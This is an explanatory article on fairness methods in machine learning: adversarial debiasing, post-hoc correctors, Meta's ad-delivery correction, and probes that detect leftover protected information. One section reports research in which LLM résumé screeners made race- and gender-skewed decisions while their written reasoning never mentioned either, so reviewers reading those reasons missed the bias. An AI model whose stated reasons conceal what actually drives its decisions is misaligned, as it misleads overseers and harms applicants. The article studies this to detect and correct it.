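One test used data on 64,000 customers whom a retailer had randomly assigned to one of three email strategies. The protected attribute was whether a customer had recently bought women's merchandise. Disparity was the share of one group whose assignments would have to change to match the other group's. An ordinary method built on the same classification framework had a disparity of 50%, and leaving the attribute out of its inputs lowered this only to 48%. FairITR reduced disparity to 5%, while the share of customers expected to visit the website fell from 18.4% to 18.3%.

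Removing either component increased the disparity. The penalty was easier to control than the adversary. Raising the penalty's weight steadily reduced the disparity, to about 2% at the highest setting, though with a growing loss of visits. Raising the adversary's weight helped only up to 0.05, after which the disparity generally grew again. The adversary was also a linear classifier, so it could miss patterns that a more complex model later built on the same hidden layer would detect.

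### How a model equalizes its scores

Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example shows what a predictor may do to satisfy an adversary on its outputs. With *r* as a person's group and *u* as the noisy reading of a hidden quality, the debiased model's score is roughly

sigmoid(0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6)

where the sigmoid function converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The table compares two people who both have a reading of *u* = 1. The true chances follow from how the researchers generated the data.

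| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of the outcome | 66% | 79% |
| Score before debiasing | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Score after debiasing | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The original scores were close to the true chances of the outcome. Debiasing reversed their order, so the person less likely to have the outcome now gets the higher score. This happens because the new score measures how far a reading is above the average for the person's own group. A reading of 1 is one point above average in group 0 but exactly average in group 1.

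If a company selects everyone who scores at least 0.65, it accepts readings of 0 or more from group 0 and 1 or more from group 1, which selects half of each group. A single cutoff on the debiased score is therefore equivalent to a different cutoff on the readings for each group, and US law forbids group-specific cutoffs on employment tests.

A representation adversary would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose one network stores *u* and *r* separately and computes *u* − *r* only in its final step, while another computes *u* − *r* first and keeps only the result. Their scores are identical, so an adversary on the outputs cannot distinguish them. An adversary on the representation would penalize the first network, because it can recover *r* directly, but not the second, because *u* − *r* has the same distribution in both groups. Yet the second network also treats people differently by group,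 but does so at an earlier step.

### Using the group without receiving it

The synthetic model received *r* as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that leaving *r* out may change nothing. If the other inputs reveal the group, a powerful enough model can infer *r* from them and make the same decisions as before. They regard that as disparate treatment, even though the model never receives the protected attribute.

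Debiasing can also harm some members of the group it is meant to help when the other inputs only partly reveal who belongs to that group. In a synthetic example, a model trained for parity between men and women gave weight to hair length, which was irrelevant to the decision but correlated with gender. A model that favors long hair selects more women, but it also favors long-haired men and penalizes short-haired women. On altered graduate admissions data, methods that used the group only in training reordered applicants within the same group and made some members of the disadvantaged group worse off.

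Lipton and colleagues also proved that the most accurate way to keep the parity gap below a given limit is to set a different cutoff for each group. They argue that methods that hide their use of group membership lose accuracy and still treat people differently. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) added that rewarding an irrelevant trait also changes people's incentives and could amplify the injustice the model was meant to correct.

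### Evidence from image models

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether real networks reconstruct the group in this way. They used CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling," "young" and "male." From nine labels they formed 72 pairs, each with one label to predict and another as the protected attribute. For each pair they trained twelve networks with increasingly strong penalties on the gap in average scores between the two groups.

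They then trained a probe, a new classifier, to predict the protected attribute from the finished network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 experiments, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The one exception was not significant. When the networks predicted whether annotators had labeled a person attractive, with sex as the protected attribute, the strongest penalties raised the probe's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

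The likely reason is the same as in the synthetic example. Raising one group's scores and lowering the other's can equalize selection rates with little loss of accuracy, but the last layer has to separate the groups to do that. The researchers found similar results with a smaller network, with a second set of photographs, and with relabeling, which changes some training labels until both groups have the same share of positive ones.

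To show that the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a model that explicitly adjusts for the group. It has one output for the task and another for the protected attribute, and its final score is a weighted sum of the two. With suitable weights, its decisions matched a penalized network's about as closely as those of a second penalized network trained from a different random start.

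The researchers then changed only the group part of the sum, replacing each person's value with a typical value for the other group. At the strongest penalties, up to 30% of people received a different decision, compared with about 7% when they retrained the same network from a new random start. Few decisions changed where the penalty had barely narrowed the gap. The 30% was measured on the imitation, so it is only an estimate of how much the penalized network relied on the group.

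Lohaus and colleagues tested penalties and relabeling, not adversaries. They did not expect the effect in the final layer of a network trained to remove group information from its representation, since the training targets that layer. They left open whether the effect occurs in earlier layers, as it does in the network that computes *u* − *r*.

An adversary on outputs is a closer match because, in its ideal form, it amounts to a parity penalty. It could therefore plausibly behave similarly, but the little direct evidence available does not show this. In Madras and colleagues' medical data, a probe identified patients' age group 78.7% of the time, both when the encoder had no fairness goal and when it had an output adversary. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 74% of the time. However, the goal in that experiment was equalized odds, which creates less pressure than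 parity to shift a whole group's scores, and age is harder to read from medical records than sex is from a photograph.

### Replies to the argument

In the published reviews of Lipton and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that the paper examined a single class of methods, so another class might reduce disparities without treating groups differently. A second reviewer observed that the methods it examined could be the best available option wherever the law permits them but forbids group-specific cutoffs. This is a strong point in practice, although it depends on courts accepting a distinction that Lipton and colleagues consider superficial.

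The third reviewer thought that developers would probably notice beforehand if the other inputs fully revealed the group. That may be true of a short loan application. Noticing helps less with photographs, because the developer knows that a face usually reveals a person's sex but can't easily remove that information.

Legal scholars disagree as well. According to Lohaus and colleagues, Joshua Kroll and others argue that building nondiscrimination into a model's original design is safer than adjusting its scores afterward. Lohaus and colleagues object that this argument relies on nobody knowing how the model works, which their tests can reveal. Jason Bent argues that training with racial data and a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Deborah Hellman argues that using a protected attribute can sometimes be lawful, even at the moment of decision. Lohaus and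 colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's, arguing that the answer depends on what the particular model does.

They also describe a possible defense. Their test treats two people as comparable if an ordinary model gives them the same score. If that model learned from biased records, such as those of the managers who overlooked 300 good workers, equal scores do not show that two people are equally qualified. Adjusting the scores by group might then correct an error. The researchers think this defense would work only in narrow circumstances and call for legal reform that would explicitly allow fairness methods.

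### Choosing a placement

An adversary on the outputs suits a developer who controls the whole system and uses it for one kind of decision. It also tends to reduce accuracy less than an adversary on internal representations. Lohaus and colleagues note that methods that clean representations tend to have worse trade-offs because they attempt something harder. But since an ideal output adversary that sees only decisions does the same job as a direct penalty, a developer should try the penalty first. An adversary that sees the full scores is worth the extra effort mainly when it can detect differences that the penalty misses, such as groups with equal averages but different spreads.

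An adversary on the representation makes more sense when other people will build on the result, as when a hospital shares patient data with several research teams. If the teams' tasks are not yet known, demographic parity is the safer goal, because only its guarantee carries over to new outcomes. The hospital must also keep the teams from combining the representation with other records that reveal the group. And it needs evidence that the group can't be recovered from the representation alone, since the adversary used in training may have been too weak to detect it.

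A developer cannot tell from either placement of the adversary whether the model treats people differently by group. To find out, the developer can run a version of Lohaus and colleagues' test, changing the inferred group and counting how many decisions change. If the group cannot be inferred from the model's last layer, the test has to start from an earlier layer or from the inputs.

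## Correcting a finished model from outside

Both placements of the adversary require training the predictor. A company that buys a credit score or a face-recognition service usually can't do that, and may not know how the system works. But the company can still add a second system that adjusts the scores, cutoffs or decisions it receives.

### A cutoff for each group

The simplest corrector replaces a single cutoff with one for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose cutoffs that satisfy a fairness criterion with the least loss to the decision maker. One cutoff per group is enough for demographic parity or equal opportunity.

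Equalized odds is harder because moving a cutoff changes the true and false positive rates together. Cutoffs that match one rate across groups usually leave the other unequal. Hardt and colleagues solve this by deciding some cases at random.

Suppose a lender buys a system that only answers yes or no. As in the earlier loan example, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would repay. The system approves 10% of the applicants in each group who would default, but 80% of those who would repay in group 1 and only 60% in group 2. Its answers contain no further information about who in group 2 would repay, so the lender can equalize the error rates only by making worse decisions about group 1. It can approve a random 74% of the group 1 applicants the system approved and a random 3% of those it rejected. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60% and a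 false positive rate of 10%, but 100 fewer people in group 1 who would repay get loans, and nobody in group 2 benefits.

A lender that receives full scores has more options, since each cutoff gives a different pair of true and false positive rates. But at any given false positive rate, the true positive rate shared by all groups can't be higher than the score allows for the group it ranks least accurately.

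Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of each criterion on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 18% chance of defaulting, and compared its profit under each criterion with the maximum it could earn by setting a separate cutoff for each race. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

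With the single cutoff, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's better accuracy for White borrowers.

This kind of correction needs little data, because the lender can calculate the cutoffs from totals for each group, without the applicants' other records. Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the original score is close to the best possible one, correcting it afterward is close to the best way of meeting the criterion. The correction doesn't make a poor score more accurate, though, and they recommend investing in better data first.

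Group cutoffs also require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers the case where the group is unknown. A second model uses a person's other data to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, and the correction uses those estimates. Lipton and colleagues objected to models that infer group membership in their hidden layers. Here a separate model infers it explicitly, which makes the practice easier to inspect but also easier to challenge in court.

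### An auditor that searches for errors

Group cutoffs can help only groups that the developer has thought of and recorded. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) proposed a corrector that finds the groups itself. Its second model, the auditor, is trained to predict the first model's errors rather than people's group, as an adversary would be.

Let *f*(*x*) be the score for a person with inputs *x*, and *y* the true outcome, 0 or 1. A test *c* assigns each person a number between −1 and 1. The scores are multiaccurate if every test in a chosen collection satisfies

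average of *c*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. A test might assign 1 to women under 30 and 0 to everyone else, in which case the condition limits how much the model overestimates young women's chances. Assigning −1 instead limits how much it underestimates them. The groups can overlap and need not be legally protected.

The correction algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs the first model's scores and a modest set of people whose outcomes are known. Suppose a lender has 1,000 such people. The system gave a score of 0.30 to each of the 200 with short credit histories, but half of them repaid. Everyone else's scores are right on average. One round works like this:

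1. The auditor, a small decision tree, learns to predict *f*(*x*) − *y*. It predicts −0.2 for people with short histories and 0 for the rest. Call this prediction *h*(*x*).
2. The program averages *h*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) over all 1,000 people. The result is 0.2 × (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.008. If α is 0.001, the scores fail the audit.
3. The program multiplies each person's odds of repaying by e^(−η*h*(*x*)), where η is the step size. With η at 1, the odds for someone with a short history rise from 0.43 to 0.52, so the score rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Nobody else's score changes.

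Three more rounds raise the score to 0.38, 0.41 and 0.43. The average in step 2 is then just under 0.001, so the program stops, although the true rate is 50%. The program also protects small groups less. If only 20 people had short histories, the same 20-point error would give an average of 0.0008, and the program would never correct it.

The full algorithm also audits scores above one half separately from those below it, because a model's false positives and false negatives may have different causes. In theory it uses new data in each round, so that the auditor doesn't fit chance patterns.

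Kim and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified faces as male or female. The network had been 98.4% accurate on celebrity photographs like those it was trained on. They corrected it using two other collections of photographs, one about four-fifths male and the other balanced by sex and skin color. The auditor did not receive the race or sex of the people pictured. For comparison, they retrained the network's last two layers on the same photographs, which an outside customer could not normally do. The table gives error rates.

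| | Original network | After Multiaccuracy Boost | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male collection, women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Mostly male collection, men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Mostly male collection, Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Balanced collection, darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Balanced collection, men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The auditor had only 855 photographs from the balanced collection, yet the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by more than two-thirds. The auditor's predictions also helped show what was wrong. The photographs with the largest predicted errors were all of women in the first round and all of darker-skinned women in the second. The smallest predicted errors in the first round were for men in suits.

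Kim and colleagues describe the method as doing no harm to groups that the model already classifies well, but the error rate for men more than quadrupled in both collections. Their formal guarantee allows a group's error rate to rise to as much as three times the old one, plus a margin that depends on the tolerance, and it covers only groups the auditor can identify. In the mostly male collection, the extra errors about men canceled most of the gain for women. The published overall error rate of 4.1% doesn't match the rates for women and men, which imply about 4.9%, down from 5.4% before the correction.

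On the Adult data, the correction reduced errors for every group Kim and colleagues measured, and the overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. But the logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues trained without debiasing had an error rate of 14.0%, so much of this improvement may have come from repairing a weak starting model. Kim and colleagues accept that poor initial training may explain some of their results, but doubt it explains all of them.

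Multiaccuracy suits tasks like medical diagnosis, where the main problem is that a model works badly for some people. It doesn't equalize selection rates or error rates. It also depends on reliable outcome data. If an employer used records from the managers who overlooked 300 good workers in group 2, the auditor would count correct predictions about those workers as errors.

### An adversary for a finished model

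A corrector can also use an adversary. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, left the original model alone and trained a second model, the adjuster, to add a correction to each score. The adversary then tries to guess the person's group from the corrected score. If *s* is the original score and *g*(*x*) the correction, training minimizes

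*L*(*s* + *g*(*x*), *s*) + λ × *L*ₐ(*s* + *g*(*x*))

The first term measures how far the corrected score is from the original. The second is a fairness penalty that grows as the adversary's guesses improve, and λ sets its weight. For yes-or-no outcomes, the adjuster adds its correction to the logarithm of the odds, so a correction of −0.2 turns a score of 0.60 into 0.55.

The formula doesn't include true outcomes, so a lender could train the adjuster on recent applicants whose sex it knows, without waiting to see who repays. The lender also doesn't need the protected attribute at decision time, as it would with group cutoffs, because the adjuster calculates its correction from the applicant's other data. But the adjuster's accuracy is measured against the original scores, so it can't learn where they are wrong.

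Eberhard and colleagues proved that the result is identical to that of ordinary adversarial debiasing if all the models are linear regressions and the fairness penalty is convex. For other models, they tested the adjuster against adversarial debiasing on three datasets, using decision trees for the main models and a logistic regression as the adversary. They repeated each test with 50 random seeds and five splits of the data. Each cell in the table lists the results for the original model, adversarial debiasing and the adjuster, in that order. The ratio is the protected group's rate of favorable predictions divided by the other group's, so 1 means demographic parity.

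| Dataset and protected attribute | Accuracy (%) | Ratio of favorable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 70.6 / 69.8 / 69.8 | 0.82 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Adult, sex | 80.4 / 78.0 / 78.0 | 0.00 / 1.03 / 1.05 |
| COMPAS, race | 66.3 / 65.9 / 65.8 | 0.70 / 1.00 / 1.01 |

The adjuster matched adversarial debiasing almost exactly, which is useful to anyone who can't retrain a model. But the results were easy to match. In the German data, 700 of the 1,000 people are good credit risks, so a lender that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than either corrected model. In the Adult data, the original model marked no women as high earners, and predicting that nobody is a high earner would be about 76% accurate. The paper also describes the corrected models as satisfying equalized odds, although the ratio it reports measures demographic parity.

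### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The best-documented correction of a large commercial system resulted from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating in housing ads by using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act to choose who saw them, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using a tool that found audiences for housing ads, and agreed to build a system to correct disparities in who saw them.

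Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company had extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and would extend it to housing and job ads in Canada.

Meta runs an auction whenever it has room to show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in the auction:

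total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the model predicts more clicks from White users, they will see the ad more often, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

VRS changes the bid and leaves that prediction as it is. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $2, an estimated action rate of 3% and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.07, so it loses to an ad whose total is 0.08. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the housing ad's total rises to 0.10 and it wins.

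A separate model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives the latest measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. Meta measures the audience using the sex that users report and race estimated from their surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The settlement's measure, variance, compares an ad's audience with its eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on Meta. For each group, the system takes the absolute difference between the group's share of the eligible audience's recent ad views and its share of this ad's views. Variance is half the sum of those differences. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views, but men account for 40% of this ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is 10%.

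Meta had to keep a minimum share of its housing ads within variance limits of 10% and 5%. The table gives results for ads with at least 300 views, taken from the outside reviewer's first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). It also gives the stricter targets that Imana and colleagues list.

| Variance limit | Target, January to April 2023 | Measured | Stricter target |
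|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta met every target in the first period, including a separate set for ads with more than 1,000 views. But the reviewer, Guidehouse, had limited independence. Meta proposed and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals that Guidehouse used to recalculate the results. In Guidehouse's test on artificial data, the privacy noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, so it probably made Meta's results look worse than they were.

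Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test by buying ads themselves. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services to lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, labeling one copy as a housing ad to switch VRS on. They avoided real housing ads because Meta could have rejected the unlabeled copy.

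In all 18 pairs of ads that tested race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Variance by sex changed less because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS on, which almost automatically makes those ads look close to the baseline. The audience figures are stronger evidence. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience for the hair-product ad without VRS, and 43% to 44% with it.

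Over all 36 pairs, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, fewer people in each of the two groups being compared saw the ad, a form of leveling down that the settlement had no rule against. These drawbacks weren't inevitable, since a different method that Imana and colleagues tried, based on splitting an ad's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS.

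VRS also seemed weaker where Meta used it voluntarily. When the researchers labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of the audience was still Black, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads. They tested only that one ad, three times for each label.

The researchers also object to the settlement's targets. Variance is calculated from views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also count each ad equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads followed the same pattern, Meta could meet a target of 81% of ads by correcting only the smaller ones, which would account for about a fifth of views. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this.

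In January 2023 the Justice Department said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since oversight was due to end. Federal pressure to keep it running has weakened since the government turned against disparate-impact claims.

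### Language models checking language models

A language model that screens job applicants answers in text, so a second language model can review its reasons, rewrite the applications it receives, or vote on the applicants too. Any of these could reduce bias, but only if the bias shows up in the text or the second model doesn't share it. The hiring experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) give reasons to doubt both conditions.

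Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview the candidates. They changed the names so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or White candidate, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

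These instructions worked with simple prompts, leaving a gap in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Details about Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

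Substantial gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture was the cause, but removing it made little difference.

A reviewer that reads the model's reasons would have missed all of this. In cases where the models' decisions were measurably biased, the researchers searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. GPT-4o may have read the text correctly, since the evidence of bias was in the pattern of decisions. A reviewer would need to compare decisions on matching résumés to find it.

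Voting cancels errors that point in different directions, but these models were all biased in the same direction. Suppose three models each interview 50% of White candidates and 58% of Black candidates, and decide independently. A majority vote would then interview 50% of White candidates and 62% of Black candidates, widening the gap from 8 points to 12. Real models would often agree on candidates, which would keep the gap closer to 8 points, but voting would not remove it.

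Removing names from résumés would not be enough either. When Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés, the models favored candidates linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A second model would have to remove such details too, and some of them may be legitimate qualifications.

The researchers got better results by changing the model's internal numbers. They first ran the model on artificial examples that differed in race or gender, and found the direction in which its representations of the two groups differed most clearly on average. Then, as the model read a real résumé, they moved its representation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

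**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v** is the representation, **u** is the direction, of length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If the two groups average 1 and 3 along **u**, then *b* is 2, and a résumé at 2.8 moves to 2. The program does this for race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text the model reads. Moving representations to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

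This editing reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all, including the tests with colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the four models and by 3.7 for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the average share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The experiments covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and the prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions. Newer models may also behave differently. More importantly for a company that rents its model, editing requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could edit only the four open models, not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Such a company could instead submit each résumé twice under different names and have a person decide when the answers differ, though this would not catch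 bias that comes from a college or another proxy.

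## Testing whether protected information is really gone

A model can still hold information about the protected attribute when training ends with the adversary guessing at chance, because a better adversary might have found it. Researchers therefore usually check with a probe, a new classifier that they train on the finished model. Probes have repeatedly found information that the adversary missed.

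### What an adversary's loss can prove

Let *A* be a person's group, *Z* the representation or score, and *L* the adversary's average cross-entropy loss. H(*A*) is the lowest loss anyone could reach without *Z*, and H(*A* | *Z*) the lowest anyone could reach with it. The difference between the two is I(*A*; *Z*), the information that *Z* holds about the group. Two lines then give a bound:

*L* = H(*A* | *Z*) + *D* ≥ H(*A* | *Z*)

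I(*A*; *Z*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *Z*) ≥ H(*A*) − *L*

*D* measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is never negative. *TEMPER*, a study of face recognition by Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), states the bound as a proposition.

With two equally large groups, H(*A*) is 0.693 nats. If a probe has a loss of 0.600 on new data, that is evidence that at least 0.093 nats of information about *A* remain. An adversary with a loss of 0.693 gives a lower bound of zero, which doesn't rule out that information remains.

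The bound can be far below the true information. In the earlier example that defeated a linear adversary, with scores of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 or 0.8 in group 2, the bound is zero. Yet the scores reveal everybody's group, so the true information is 0.693, the maximum. A probe can therefore show that removal failed, but not that it worked.

The adversary's task is also harder than a probe's, because a probe trains on a model that no longer changes. Each update to the predictor works against the adversary's current weights, and can shift information about the group into a form those weights don't detect. The adversary then has only a few steps to learn to detect it before the predictor changes again.

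### Tweets that still revealed race

Elazar and Goldberg gave the first clear demonstration in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with an adversary that used gradient reversal to hide the author's race. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and word choice. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

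After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. The researchers then froze the network and trained a probe with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. The probe was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

They repeated the test with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and with two other protected attributes. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case. The table gives the probe's accuracy.

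| Task and protected attribute | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only about a sixth for gender. The adversary's accuracy would have made all four look about equally successful.

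Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the network had merely memorized its training tweets, hiding race well in those and badly in others. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The probes were still right about race 58% to 64% of the time, which ruled out memorization as the explanation.

Some people are also more exposed than the average of 56% suggests. The researchers trained the mood model ten times, each time with a new probe. For 946 of the 10,000 test tweets, at least nine of the ten probes gave the same answer, and 82% of those answers were right. These tweets tended to contain rarer words, and the network may have seen those words too seldom during training to learn to hide what they reveal.

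Strengthening the adversary had uneven results:

- **Size.** Larger adversaries did not reduce the leakage of race from the mood model. For gender, increasing the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 cut the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units cut it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but with 5,000 units it was 60.2%, higher than with no adversary at all.
- **Weight.** Tripling the weight on the adversary's loss raised the probe's accuracy for race to 60.2%. At five times the weight, the mood model learned nothing.
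- **Number.** Two adversaries left the probe at 57.4% for race, and five brought it down to 54.8%. With ten, the researchers could not train the main task.

When the training data was skewed so that mood correlated with race, the probe could still predict race with 60.6% accuracy after training with one adversary. Using five adversaries lowered this to 58.6%, but using two or three raised it. The diverse adversaries described earlier are one response to this problem, but they also need to be checked with a probe.

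### Chest X-rays with small gaps and a visible sex

In 2026, Parikh and colleagues found much greater leakage. Their models looked for edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in chest X-rays. They trained one kind of adversary to remove information about the patient's sex outright and another to remove it within each outcome class. They tried eight adversary strengths, with five runs each. The table gives average results.

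| Condition and type of removal | Probe's AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, outright | 0.950 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| Edema, within each outcome class | 0.952 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Cardiomegaly, outright | 0.947 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| Cardiomegaly, within each outcome class | 0.944 | 0.105 | 0.078 |

In the researchers' other tests, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 after ordinary training, so the adversaries had removed very little. A developer who looked only at the equalized-odds gaps in the first and third rows might have thought that removal had worked. Removal within each outcome class also left the larger gaps, even though it is the kind that should equalize error rates.

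A model can have small gaps between the sexes even if its representation reveals sex, because the output layers need not use everything in the representation. In ordinary models, a probe predicting sex within each outcome class reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the representation but only about 0.61 on the final score. Parikh and colleagues point out that gaps can also shrink because the diagnoses get worse. They do not know why adversaries failed on these images.

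### Face templates and the choice of probe

A face-recognition system stores a list of numbers, called a template, for each person it can recognize. Someone who steals the templates can infer people's gender and ethnicity from them. Öztürk and colleagues developed TEMPER, which compresses each template while training against a classifier that predicts these attributes. TEMPER also trains on past versions of the templates, so that the classifier can still detect the attributes if the compression goes back to an earlier way of encoding them.

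Leakage here is the accuracy of the best of four kinds of probe, averaged over the groups. With gender leakage at or below 52.5%, TEMPER recognized 82.4% of genuine matches at a setting that wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. The rate was 97.6% with the original templates and 76.7% with the best earlier method.

Their experiments also show several ways to underestimate leakage. In one variant of TEMPER, the training classifier received templates with random noise added, while the system stored them without noise. The classifier never exceeded 51.8% accuracy in predicting gender, but a probe trained on the stored templates reached at least 62.2%.

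A badly built probe can fail whether or not the protected information is gone. One neural-network probe assigned every face to the larger group because the researchers had not rescaled its inputs or given the groups equal weight.

Measured leakage also depends on the probe's training data. The researchers trained most of the study's probes on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. When they instead trained probes on photographs from the test collection, using different people from those in the test, ethnicity leakage at one TEMPER setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. At every setting they tested this way, ethnicity leakage was above the level they had defined as close to chance.

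No method could completely remove an attribute such as gender from a template that still identifies people perfectly, because anyone who works out whose template it is can look up that person's gender. Öztürk and colleagues therefore claim protection only for people who are not in the attacker's labeled data.

### Protecting one vector and exposing another

Language models raise a similar problem, because a company may store their internal numbers and reuse them for search or monitoring. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that summarizes hospital notes. They used gradient reversal to try to remove patients' recorded race from the representation of the last piece of text the model reads before it starts writing. With five equally common racial categories, random guessing is right 20% of the time.

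Probes recovered race from this representation 20.3% to 20.6% of the time, compared with 22% to 23% for a model trained the same way but without adversarial pressure. But a company might instead store the average representation over the whole text, and probes recovered race from that average 27% to 33% of the time. Training the adversary on the average helped little: in the best case, a probe still recovered race 30.8% of the time.

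The result also depended on when training stopped. The figures above come from step 1,200, which the researchers chose using validation data. By step 2,000 the probes were back up to about 23%, so almost all of the improvement had disappeared.

Even at step 1,200, the improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the linear probe ran from 18.8% to 21.9%, which is compatible with anything from no leakage to almost as much as before. Hiding race in one vector also offers little protection if the same people can read the generated summaries. A classifier that read them identified race 29.9% of the time, and it did about as well on summaries written by people.

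### Why removal is hard for ordinary networks

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give a theoretical reason to expect leakage. Their theorem concerns deterministic networks, which always turn the same input into the same output. If every layer also turns different inputs into different outputs, then

I(*A*; *Z*) = I(*A*; *X*)

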